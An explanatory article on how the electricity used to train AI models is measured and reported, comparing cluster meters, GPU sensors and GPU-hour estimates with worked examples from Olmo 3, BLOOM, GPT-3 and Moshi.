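# Energy used in AI model training: how it is measured and reported, and why cluster meters and GPU-hour counts disagree

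## What a training-energy figure is made of

Training an AI model means running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. The program usually runs on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips at once. The chips use electricity throughout, as do their servers, the network connecting the servers and the building's cooling equipment. Some developers publish a total for this electricity, usually in megawatt-hours, when they release a model. They may read it from a power meter, add up readings from sensors on the chips, or multiply hours of machine time by an assumed wattage. These methods cover different equipment and different hours, so careful estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

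### Watts, watt-hours and GPU-hours

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is power added up over time, so a 1,000-watt heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A thousand kWh make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a thousand MWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh).

Reported energy figures range from tens of kilowatt-hours to more than ten gigawatt-hours. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model for eight hours on a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew about 7.9 kW and used 62 kWh. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell,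 2026) estimates about 12.3 GWh for the entire development of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models.

Large training runs are spread over many servers, called nodes. A node typically holds eight graphics processors (GPUs) together with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. A group of nodes on a fast network forms a cluster. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a small current example with four nodes of eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs each, a separate 800-gigabit-per-second network link for every GPU, and one storage system that all four nodes share. Developers submit their training program to a scheduler, software that reserves nodes for the job and releases them when it ends. A job can take days or months; GPT-3's training occupied 10,000 GPUs for 14.8 days.

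Multiplying those two numbers gives about 3.55 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated or used for one hour. Cloud companies bill by the GPU-hour (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*), so a developer nearly always has the count, while power readings are usually impossible to recover months later. But a GPU-hour measures machine time, so the same count can correspond to very different amounts of electricity. In one stage of training an Olmo 3 model, one group of GPUs generated text and another used that text to update the model. Both groups logged the same number of GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that generation took 3,575 kWh and updating took 768 kWh, because the GPUs doing the updates spent most of their time waiting.

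Converting GPU-hours to energy requires a wattage. The easiest to find is the thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated maximum sustained power for a chip or a server. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a TDP of 700 W, and the eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven has a TDP of 10.2 kW. Board power, by contrast, is the power a GPU card alone is drawing at a given moment, according to its built-in sensor.

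### From the building's supply to the chip

Electricity enters a data centre through the utility's meter and passes through transformers and switchgear. One branch feeds chillers, pumps and lights. The other goes to an uninterruptible power system (UPS), whose batteries bridge short outages, and from there through distribution boards to the computer room. At Brookhaven, an overhead power rail feeds power distribution units, which are strips of outlets mounted in the rack, and six of those outlets feed the node. The node's own power supplies then convert the current for the GPUs and other components.

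An operator can put a meter at almost any of these points, and each position gives a different quantity.

| Where the meter sits | What the reading covers |
|---|---|
| Utility supply | The whole building: computing, cooling, conversion losses, lighting |
| UPS output | All computing equipment, plus losses in the wiring and distribution boards after the UPS |
| Output of the distribution boards | All computing equipment, plus the smaller losses between board and rack |
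| Rack outlets or server input | Whole nodes, including their fans and power-supply losses |
| Sensor on the GPU card | Board power only |

A cluster meter records the electricity entering a cluster's racks or rooms, whatever jobs are running. It measures equipment that no chip sensor covers, but it combines the electricity used by everyone on the cluster. It can also include equipment other than computers. The Brookhaven rack, for example, has a cooling unit in its rear door that draws power from the rack's own outlets. On-chip sensor readings are easy to match to a particular job, but they miss most of the surrounding equipment and may also be inaccurate.

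IT energy is the electricity used by all computing equipment (nodes, network and storage). Facility energy is IT energy plus cooling, power conversion and the building's other loads. Dividing facility energy by IT energy gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE). A PUE of 1.2 means cooling, power conversion and other building loads add 20% to IT energy. Patterson and colleagues report values between 1.09 and 1.12 for the Google data centres that trained four large models in 2019 and 2020, compared with a US average of 1.59 in 2020.

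PUE depends on when and where energy is measured, though people mostly treat it as a constant. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines PUE over twelve continuous months, so applying the number to a three-week run in August assumes that August was an average month. The standard also allows three measurement points for IT energy: the UPS output, the distribution board output, or the equipment input. European Union reporting rules from 2024 use the UPS by default.

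Measuring IT energy at the UPS includes some wiring losses, which makes the denominator larger and the PUE lower. Multiplying that PUE by power measured at the server omits those losses, because the server reading excludes them and the PUE doesn't count them as overhead. The effect is probably small compared with the other errors in a typical estimate, but it always lowers the figure.

Server fans do cooling work, but they sit inside the rack and the standard counts them as IT. A building that replaced them with more efficient liquid cooling could therefore use less energy in total but have a higher PUE. For reasons like this, ISO/IEC rule out using PUE to compare data centres.

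### The full sum and the shortcut

With these terms in place, the energy of a training run has a simple general form:

Facility energy = PUE × (node power, summed over all nodes and all hours, + network energy + storage energy)

Node power is the sum of the power drawn by GPUs, CPUs, memory, network cards and fans. "Network energy" here means the energy used by switches and other equipment outside the nodes. The formula is exact as long as the PUE covers the same period and metering point as the other terms, so the difficulty is in obtaining the values.

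Patterson and colleagues calculate training energy by multiplying hours, number of processors, average power per processor and PUE. Their "power per processor" includes each chip's share of the power used by its server's memory, fans, network interface and host processor. For GPT-3, OpenAI measured 330 W per GPU on that basis, and the PUE was 1.10. With 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days, the formula gives the published 1,287 MWh to within rounding.

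Outsiders rarely have a measured average, and many developers don't record one. They take a shortcut instead:

Energy ≈ GPU-hours × TDP of the chip

Meta used this method for its Llama models, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Some people also multiply the result by a PUE, and others don't. For GPT-3, whose GPUs had a TDP of 300 W, the method without a PUE gives 1,066 MWh, which is about 17% too low.

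The shortcut leaves out four things that the full sum includes. The most obvious is the rest of the server. Eight H100s at their full rating would draw 5.6 kW, but the Brookhaven node drew 7.9 kW while training the language model, so at least 2.3 kW went to something other than the GPUs.

Network switches and storage are missing too. Most software tools for estimating energy also ignore them, on the grounds that they add little to the load of a single task (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023, *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?*). That is reasonable for the small experiments in that paper, but much less obviously so for a run across thousands of nodes. Even if the switches were metered, it would be hard to assign a run its share of their energy, because network equipment often draws much the same power whether or not it is busy (Jagannadharao, Beckage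 and colleagues, 2024, *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation*).

An energy figure calculated from GPU-hours leaves out cooling and power conversion unless someone applies a power usage effectiveness (PUE) factor. It also leaves out hours missing from the log, such as those spent on crashed attempts, restarts, or nodes reserved before the job began.

The shortcut does overstate one term, the power the chips draw, because it assumes they run at their TDP, a ceiling they seldom stay at for long. When the Brookhaven team trained an image classifier with small batches of data, the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time and the whole node drew 4.7 kW. The shortcut gives 5.6 kW, about a fifth too high, even though it counts only the GPUs. Google's TPU v3, a chip the company designed for machine learning, also drew less than its TDP when training large models. Patterson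 and colleagues measured 245 to 310 W per chip, including the server's share, against a TDP of 450 W.

So the errors have opposite signs, and which is larger depends on the hardware and the job. Both occur for the pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model, which used about 1.05 million H100 GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate its facility energy at 1,423 MWh. They sampled GPU power several times a second, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment, and multiplied again by a PUE of 1.2. Dividing out both factors gives an average of roughly 650 W per GPU. The shortcut would assume 700 W, overstating GPU energy by about 50 MWh, but would omit some 740 MWh for servers, network and cooling. Its total would be 735 MWh, about half the fuller estimate. The 1.74 is a general figure from the research group Epoch AI, not a measurement of that cluster, so the true gap could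 be somewhat narrower or wider.

Using the server's TDP instead of the chip's includes the missing components, but counts them at their maximum power. Newkirk and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with metered energy for a set of H100 training jobs. Estimates from chip ratings were off by 27% on average, and those from server ratings by 37%. They treat the chip-based estimate as a lower bound and the server-based estimate as an upper bound. These bounds held for all of their language-model jobs, but the image-classifier job, which loaded the hardware lightly, used less energy than the lower bound.

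### How energy figures entered model reports

The practice of estimating training energy goes back largely to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran the public code of several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power of the GPUs and processors, and scaled the average up to the training times in the original papers, with a PUE of 1.58. They estimated about 1,500 kWh for BERT, a widely used Google model, and 656,000 kWh for an automated search for a better model design. The second estimate became notorious. Two years later Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, put the search at 7,500 kWh. It had used small stand-in tasks, while Strubell's team had understandably assumed full-size ones. Google had an interest in the lower number, but it also had the records, and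 the episode is a good argument for the main request Strubell's team made, that developers measure and publish energy themselves. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, released an online calculator for those who could not measure. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, repeated the request and said that outside estimates of emissions had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000.

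Some developers include a line or a table on energy in their model reports, though most still publish nothing. Morrison and colleagues describe the 2022 study of BLOOM, an open language model, as the most thorough; it included the power of the idle cluster and the emissions from making the hardware. Meta's Llama reports covered the final training runs and assumed that GPUs ran at full rated power throughout. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, still uses a similar method, multiplying roughly 2 million GPU-hours by an assumed 560 W per processor module to get 1.1 GWh. Unusually, it lists what that figure leaves out: post-training, evaluation, experiments, the time that reserved machines stood idle, and some phases missing from its table of runs. For the whole project, it reports 9 million GPU-hours and about 5 GWh.

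## Deciding which runs and which equipment to count

A counting boundary is the stated list of runs, hours and equipment that an energy figure includes. A developer has to choose it before measuring anything, because missing readings can't be recovered later. The developer decides which training stages and hours to count, and whether to include experiments as well as the run that produced the released model. The developer also decides whether to count only the GPUs or the servers and building too, and whether to add the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

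For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues published enough detail to support at least five different totals:

| Counting boundary | Energy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the larger model, GPUs only | 0.68 GWh |
| The same run, with servers, network and building | 1.42 GWh |
| All final runs, for both model sizes | 1.95 GWh |
| Final runs and development runs | 10.25 GWh |
| Final runs, development runs and synthetic data | 12.3 GWh |

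Three of the five totals (1.42, 1.95 and 12.3 GWh) are reported directly, and the other two are calculated from the reported overhead factor and emissions. The largest total is 18 times the smallest, but each is correct for the runs and equipment it includes.

Life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects, also begins with deciding what to count. The analyst first names a functional unit, which is the product or service that the resources were used to produce. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) applies the method to machine learning, with different units for different people. A developer may want to know the resources used for a whole family of models, while a user may want to know those used for a batch of queries.

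People usually want one of three totals for training energy. Someone planning to repeat the work needs the energy of the final run, meaning the run or chain of runs that produced the released model. Someone asking how much energy it took to develop the model also needs to count the experiments, parameter searches and failed attempts around the final run. A funder or regulator asking how much energy the whole project used will want all of that, plus the energy for models the group never released and tests it ran after training ended.

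### Stages of training and synthetic data

Developers train current language models in several stages. Olmo 3 began with pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text by training on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Mid-training continued on a smaller, carefully chosen set. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant. It included supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and learns from automatic checks of whether they are right. The team trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Each size came in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length first.

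Pretraining used 1,727 MWh, or 89% of the energy of all the final runs, so counting only pretraining gives a fairly close estimate of the energy needed to repeat those runs. It gives a poor estimate for the whole project, because pretraining took only 49% of the total GPU-hours, including experiments.

Leaving out post-training understates energy use more for reasoning models. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 98.5 MWh, about 17 times the 5.7 MWh for the Instruct model of the same size. Generating answers during RL accounted for 87% of the Think model's post-training energy. Those answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the Think model was trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of them, compared with 564 million for Instruct.

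That ratio of 17 also depends on the boundary, because it leaves out a round of SFT that both models shared. Counting that round in full for each model lowers the ratio to about 4, and counting the whole shared base lowers it to 1.06, a difference of only 6%. The ratio of 17 is relevant to adding reasoning to an existing model, while the 6% difference is closer to what matters for someone starting from nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the ratio is less than 2 even when the shared training is left out.

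Synthetic data (training text that other AI models write) is easy to overlook because developers often produce it on different machines. The Olmo 3 team used Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips, for about 4.87 million hours of data generation. Each MI250X contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count as separate GPUs drawing 200 W each, compared with about 600 W for an H100 doing equivalent work. Data generation took more than three times as many GPU-hours as all the final runs together but nearly the same energy, about 2.0 GWh compared with 1.95 GWh for the final runs.

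The data-generation estimate is probably the weakest part of the accounting. It combines an assumed wattage with the overhead factor of the team's Texas cluster, although the data was generated on Frontier, a different facility. Leaving data generation out would still be worse, at least for estimating the total energy used to make the models. Someone repeating the training would need to use this energy again only if the developer had not published the data.

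### Final runs and development runs

Most developers that publish a figure count only the final run. This is reasonable because a final run has a clear start and end, its logs usually survive, and developers who report one are at least trying to describe the same kind of thing. However, the final run can be a small part of the work of developing a model.

Olmo 3 took 8.34 million H100 GPU-hours, not counting data generation. The final runs used 1.49 million of those and development runs the other 6.85 million, or 82.2%. Measured by GPU energy, the development share was 80.9%, slightly lower because GPUs drew a little less power on average during development. The shares by stage were as follows:

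| Stage | GPU-hours, all runs | GPU-hours, final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| RL, updating the model | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| RL, generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

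Development made up the smallest share of GPU-hours in pretraining because the final runs were so large. Pretraining still took the most experimentation, about 2.8 million GPU-hours. In mid-training, the team spent 2.4 million GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with different mixtures of data, to prepare for final runs that took only 62,000. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high total to the number of stages, since each needs its own trials to choose settings and data.

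The final runs used 16% of the 12.3 GWh total, which includes development and synthetic data. The total is about six times the final-run energy, or about five times if synthetic data is excluded.

A year earlier, much the same group had published a development figure for the earlier OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025). They counted 459 MWh for 813 development runs and 913 MWh for final runs. They reported that development amounted to about 50% of training, using the energy of the final runs as the denominator. Development was 33% of the combined total.

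The 2026 paper gives this earlier result as about 50% of total compute, and elsewhere describes development as roughly equal to final training. Neither matches the 2025 numbers. The error matters because the 2026 paper uses 50% as the baseline for its own figure of 82.2% of total GPU-hours. Measured in energy, development rose from 33% of the total to 81%, or from half the energy of the final runs to more than four times that energy. The growth was therefore steeper than the 2026 paper suggests.

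Even the 33% depends on which runs are counted as final. The 913 MWh includes 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. These models seem to belong under development, and moving them there raises development's share of the total to 40%.

Other projects with usable records also spent most of their energy or computing time outside the final run. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) found in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* that the final run took 37% of the energy used by BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM. Abandoned or intermediate designs can also be large. One such model, with 104 billion parameters, accounted for another 23%.

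Moshi, a speech model that the French lab Kyutai built over nine months, is at the low end for the share of a project that goes to final training. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used Kyutai's internal logs to estimate that the project took about 3 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh. Final training took less than 4% of the total, design and tuning 71%, and debugging and failed runs together almost 14%. Ablations (runs that change or remove one ingredient to see what it contributes) and safety analyses took 11%, mostly after the final model existed. That 11% belongs in a project total, but it is hard to argue that producing the model required it. The logs held no power readings and the study assumed the same average power for every run, so these percentages are shares of GPU-hours.

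Large commercial developers publish no comparable figures, but their finances give some indication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The research totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, come from stock-market filings. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they divided the number of calculations in each released model's training by an assumed hardware speed, then multiplied by an assumed rental price. One video model, which they estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million, made up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. Without it, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%.

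Morrison and colleagues cite this range of 10 to 23% as independent support for their result. The range supports the general pattern, but the denominators differ. Denain and Wu measure spending, and a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often, so the final runs' share of energy could be higher than their share of spending. Denain and Wu's research totals also include basic research and synthetic data, so the 16% for Olmo 3 is a better comparison than the 18%, which excludes data generation.

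### Development that serves later models

One could reasonably object to attributing all this to one model, because experiments produce knowledge, code and data that a developer uses again, and some produce models of their own. BigScience, for example, released several of its smaller models, including versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. If the Olmo 3 team's 2.4 million GPU-hours of data-mixing experiments also improve its next model, attributing all of them to Olmo 3 overstates how many Olmo 3 needed.

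Every model also benefits from earlier work. Olmo 3 benefited from experiments on earlier OLMo models, and no one counts the energy for those experiments toward its total. For a group that releases models steadily, the work each model draws from earlier ones should roughly balance the work it contributes to later ones. But while budgets are growing, each model contributes more than it draws, so its total probably includes some energy that should count toward later models.

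López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that final training took such a small share of Moshi's compute partly because Kyutai was a new lab and partly because few others had built such a model. Final training took 15.5% of the compute for Moshi's text model, a well-understood kind of system, but only 3.9% for the main stage of the novel speech model. Knowledge from earlier work apparently saves a lot of experimentation, though most of the compute still goes to development.

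Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though both can copy ideas from larger competitors. An estimate of what a newcomer would need to build a comparable model should therefore include some development work, unless the newcomer has the complete training recipe and plans to follow it exactly.

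Another way to avoid the problem is to report one figure for a family of models, or for everything a company trained in a year, because then nobody has to decide which model an experiment was for. Denain and Wu's percentages work roughly this way, and final runs are still a minority of the total. Sharing development among more models reduces each model's share, but the electricity used stays the same. The objection is a good reason not to fold development into a single model's figure, but a weak reason to leave it unreported, since a developer can list it on a separate line. Morrison and colleagues ask for at least a multiplier, such as "development took four times the final run".

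### GPUs, servers, buildings and hours

A researcher comparing two training methods on the same machines may need to count only the GPUs, but any figure for electricity demand or emissions has to include the servers, network and cooling too.

A developer that changes this boundary between reports also makes its own figures hard to compare. For the earlier OLMo models, the 2025 paper counted GPU power and the building's overhead, left out the rest of the servers, and described the result as a lower bound. The Olmo 3 accounting includes the rest of the computing equipment. Morrison and colleagues report that emissions rose about eightfold, from 493 to 4,251 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). Applying the Olmo 3 server factor to the earlier models raises their total to about 840 tonnes and reduces the increase to fivefold.

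The best-known attempt to separate these layers is the carbon accounting for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. The model's 2022 technical report, *BLOOM*, attributes 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent to training, 45 to idle consumption and 11 to equipment manufacture, for a total of 81. Luccioni and colleagues give nearly the same figures for training and manufacture, but only 14.6 tonnes for idle consumption and 50.5 tonnes in total.

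The lower figure for BLOOM's idle emissions is almost certainly right. The BLOOM researchers measured the power drawn by their cluster, part of the Jean Zay supercomputer in France. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. "Idle consumption" here means the 91 kW that the equipment would draw without any training. At the French grid's 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the higher figure of 45 tonnes would require about 278 kW of idle power throughout the 118-day run. That is more than the whole cluster drew while training.

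BLOOM's widely quoted training energy, 433 MWh, was calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the run's 1,082,990 GPU-hours by 400 W, the TDP of its NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues, whose study is one of the most careful in the field, explain that they could not track power for the entire run and that the GPUs were busy nearly all the time. The resulting 433,196 kWh excludes CPUs and building overhead.

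Adding idle consumption to the estimate based on the GPUs' rated power accounts for the missing equipment but counts some electricity twice, because the rated power and the 64 kW for idle servers both include what the GPUs draw when idle. With this double counting, the published parts add up to 690 MWh. Running a 200 kW cluster for 118 days takes about 568 MWh, which is probably the best available estimate of what BLOOM's final run used.

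The choice of hours matters because reserved machines use a lot of electricity even when idle. In the same measurements, the cluster drew 46% as much power with its servers on and nothing running as it did during training. Counting only running hours suits someone who wants to repeat the run on a well-managed cluster. To measure a project's energy use, it is better to count the whole reservation, because the machines drew power while reserved for the project and nobody else could use them.

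Whether to count idle equipment often depends on who else could have used it. López-Rauhut and colleagues left out idle servers because Kyutai rented from a cloud company, which they assumed gave unused servers to other customers. That assumption is fair for rented machines but would be wrong for a cluster reserved for one developer. They also quote the report on Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, which excludes compute from development, interruptions and "other sources of inefficiency". These exclusions make the figure smaller, but readers know what to add because the report discloses them.

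### Manufacture

Operational energy is the energy equipment uses while it runs. Embodied energy is the energy used to make the equipment, and embodied emissions are the emissions from making it. Some studies also include transport and disposal. To calculate a training run's share of embodied emissions, an analyst divides the estimated emissions from making a server by the hours it is expected to work over its lifetime, then multiplies by the server-hours the run used.

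Estimating the emissions from manufacturing hardware and assigning them to a training run involves guesswork at every step. For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed 2,500 kg of CO2 equivalent for a server without GPUs, based on the maker's data for a similar model. They added 150 kg for each GPU, using an outside estimate because NVIDIA had published no figure. They then assumed the equipment would last six years and be in use 85% of the time. Morrison and colleagues used the same manufacturing total, 3,700 kg for an eight-GPU server, but spread it over four years of continuous use. López-Rauhut and colleagues also assume four years, but at 60% use, which assigns two-thirds more manufacturing emissions to each hour of use than continuous use would.

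Manufacturing the hardware accounted for 22% of the emissions in the BLOOM study and about 4% for Olmo 3. Embodied emissions per GPU-hour were similar, and most of the difference comes from the electricity supply. BLOOM ran on low-carbon French power, while the Olmo 3 team's Texas supply emitted almost six times as much per kilowatt-hour. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated the embodied share of training emissions for a large set of published models and found a median of 23% and a range of 12% to 58%.

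Leaving out manufacturing affects an energy figure much less than it affects a figure for metal depletion. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare manufacturing and operation using primary energy, which counts the fuel and other natural sources consumed to supply the electricity. Manufacturing contributed only a small part of Moshi's total of 68 terajoules. Its share of emissions was larger, mainly because chip factories release fluorinated gases. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the hardware accounts for nearly all of the metal depletion, which a figure limited to operation would miss.

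## Measuring power at the chip, the server and the cluster

The most direct way to measure training energy is to record power while the training runs. Instruments range from a sensor on each GPU to the meter on the building's electricity supply. Those further from the chip cover more equipment, but they usually take readings less often, and their readings are harder to attribute to a particular training run.

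| Instrument | What it covers | Typical time between readings | Typical error | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor | One GPU card | 0.02 to 0.1 seconds | About 5% | Any user of the machine |
| Processor counters | CPUs, often memory | About 0.001 seconds | About 2 W on Intel chips | Users with extra permissions |
| Server's management controller | The whole node | Often 5 minutes | Depends on the server | Administrators |
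| Rack power unit | Everything plugged into it | Often 1 minute | Depends on the product | Data-centre staff |
| Cluster or building meter | Everything it supplies | Often 15 minutes | About 1% for a billing meter | The operator or utility |

### Turning readings into energy

A power reading gives the watts at one moment, or the average over a short window. To get energy, software multiplies each reading by the length of time it stands for and adds up the results:

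Energy ≈ (power 1 × interval 1) + (power 2 × interval 2) + …

Suppose a GPU draws 700 W for nine seconds, then 200 W for one second while it waits for data, and repeats this for an hour. Its average power is 650 W, so it uses 0.65 kWh. Software that reads the power once a second will measure this correctly. Software that reads it every ten seconds will sample the same point in the cycle each time. If that point is in the busy part, every reading is 700 W and the calculated total is 0.70 kWh, about 8% too high. If it is in the pause, the calculated total is 0.20 kWh.

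Slow sampling distorts the average most when its interval matches the length of the work cycle, because every reading then falls at the same point in the cycle. Reading every seven seconds would fix this, even though it is still slow, because the readings would fall at different points and one in ten would land in the pause. Over a run of several weeks with steps of uneven length, readings taken minutes apart can still give a good average, but they are nearly useless for a ten-minute experiment.

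### The GPU's own sensor

On most modern NVIDIA cards, the incoming current passes through small resistors, and a chip on the board calculates the board power, which includes the card's memory, from the voltage across them. Any user can get this reading without administrator rights through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on NVML. AMD provides a similar interface for its GPUs.

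Researchers often treat these readings as correct. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), which tests a way of predicting power without a meter, uses them as its reference because external meters are hard to install across a large cluster. For two types of GPU, it also checks them against the power entering the server.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined the sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between heavy work and idling at a controlled rate. For the cards they had on hand, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the GPU, taking 5,000 readings a second.

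NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave an accuracy of ±5 W. Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power drawn, at roughly ±5%, which is 35 W for a GPU drawing 700 W. They attribute it mainly to manufacturing tolerances in the resistors. The error hardly changes on any one card, so comparing two programs on the same card is sound, but a difference of a few per cent between two cards could come entirely from their sensors.

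The timing of the readings causes larger errors. The A100 reports a new value every 100 milliseconds (ms), but that value is an average over only the last 25 ms, so power use during the other 75 ms is not measured. In one test, a single calculation repeated four times produced readings from 80 W to 200 W. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap. Its default reading is an average over the past second, which is steadier but lags behind changes in power. NVIDIA has also changed the default reading on some cards between driver versions, so it helps to record the driver version and the option used.

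Yang and colleagues tested how much this affects energy measurements using nine ordinary programs, including three from machine-learning benchmarks. When they ran each program once and accepted the readings, the average error was 39%. They then ran each program repeatedly, added short delays so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work, and discarded the readings from the first moments. The average error fell to about 5%, roughly what the resistors alone would cause.

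The 39% figure probably matters little for a long training run, which repeats similar steps many thousands of times. The gaps should average out unless the steps are synchronized with the sensor's 100 ms cycle. The 5% error is more of a concern, because taking more readings from the same card does not reduce it.

If the errors on each card are independent, the percentage error shrinks as more cards are measured. The total error in joules still grows, and *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) warns that small errors on each device accumulate in large clusters. Yang and colleagues found no pattern in these errors by model or manufacturer, which suggests that the errors are largely independent. But the RTX 3090 and the A100 both read about 5% low in their energy tests, so a shared bias remains possible.

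NVIDIA's data-centre cards also keep a running total of energy in millijoules. Software can read the total at the start and end of a run and subtract. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because one-second power averages blur short events. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls the counter "exact for the purpose", while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) calls naive use of it unreliable and cites the 25% sampling that Yang and colleagues found.

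Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, though, not the counter. If the counter adds up values from the same intermittent sensor, it has the same gaps and resistor error, so "exact" is too strong. If it samples continuously, only the resistor error remains. For a run lasting weeks, the difference is probably small either way.

Workstation and consumer cards generally lack the counter. The software in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* therefore labels every energy figure as coming from the counter, from sampled power, or from neither, and never accepts zero as a measurement. Both are good rules for anyone, since a broken counter that returns zero would make a training run look much more efficient than it was.

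The hardware covered by a GPU power reading can also vary. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its default reading covered the GPU, while its "instant" reading also rose with CPU activity and apparently covered the whole package. Someone who switched between the two options would change which hardware was counted without noticing.

AMD's sensors need separate testing. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares sensors on the chip, elsewhere on the board and at the node for the MI250X and MI300. The Olmo 3 team generated its synthetic data on Frontier, an exascale supercomputer with AMD GPUs, and assumed that each processor drew 200 W. With access to Frontier's sensors, the team could probably have measured the power instead.

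### Processor counters and tools that combine readings

A GPU reading is a poor substitute for a server reading. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tried to predict the total energy of machines running language models from GPU readings alone, and the average error was between 28% and 44%, depending on the model. The errors might be smaller for training, which usually loads the hardware more steadily than answering queries, as those machines were doing, but GPU readings would still leave out the server's other equipment.

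Intel processors have built-in energy counters, known as Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). Modern server versions give separate totals for the processor and memory. According to *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026), the counters update about every millisecond and are usually within 2 W of the true power. Some AMD processors offer compatible counters, but there is less evidence that they are accurate.

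Reading RAPL often requires special permissions, which users of shared machines may not have. RAPL also stores its energy total in a 32-bit register, which restarts from zero when it fills up. On a busy processor that can happen within minutes, so software that reads the counter only at the start and end of a long job will get a meaningless number.

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) compared nvidia-smi, NVML and a popular software tool with a calibrated external meter that measured all the power entering a server with four H100s. In the main test, they trained 500 small image-classification models on one of the GPUs, for 53,850 epochs (passes through the training data) in total. To isolate the GPU's share of the metered power, they subtracted the RAPL readings and a fixed 811 W for the rest of the server.

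For single epochs, the energy from nvidia-smi agreed poorly with the meter, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The software requested ten readings a second, but in 39% of epochs it received no more than ten readings in about 12 seconds. When Kocher and colleagues read NVML directly in a follow-up test, the correlation rose to 0.99, so most of the disagreement came from the program that fetched the readings rather than the sensor. They did not identify the exact cause, but starting nvidia-smi afresh for every query takes time that a direct NVML call avoids.

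For complete training runs, even nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99. That does not make its totals correct, since a tool that always reported half the true energy would have a perfect correlation. The median run used 67 watt-hours, and nvidia-smi was typically about 8 watt-hours too low, or 12%. Sensor error may not explain all of that gap. The 811 W subtracted for the rest of the server was a lower bound, so the GPU's share probably still included some power used by other components.

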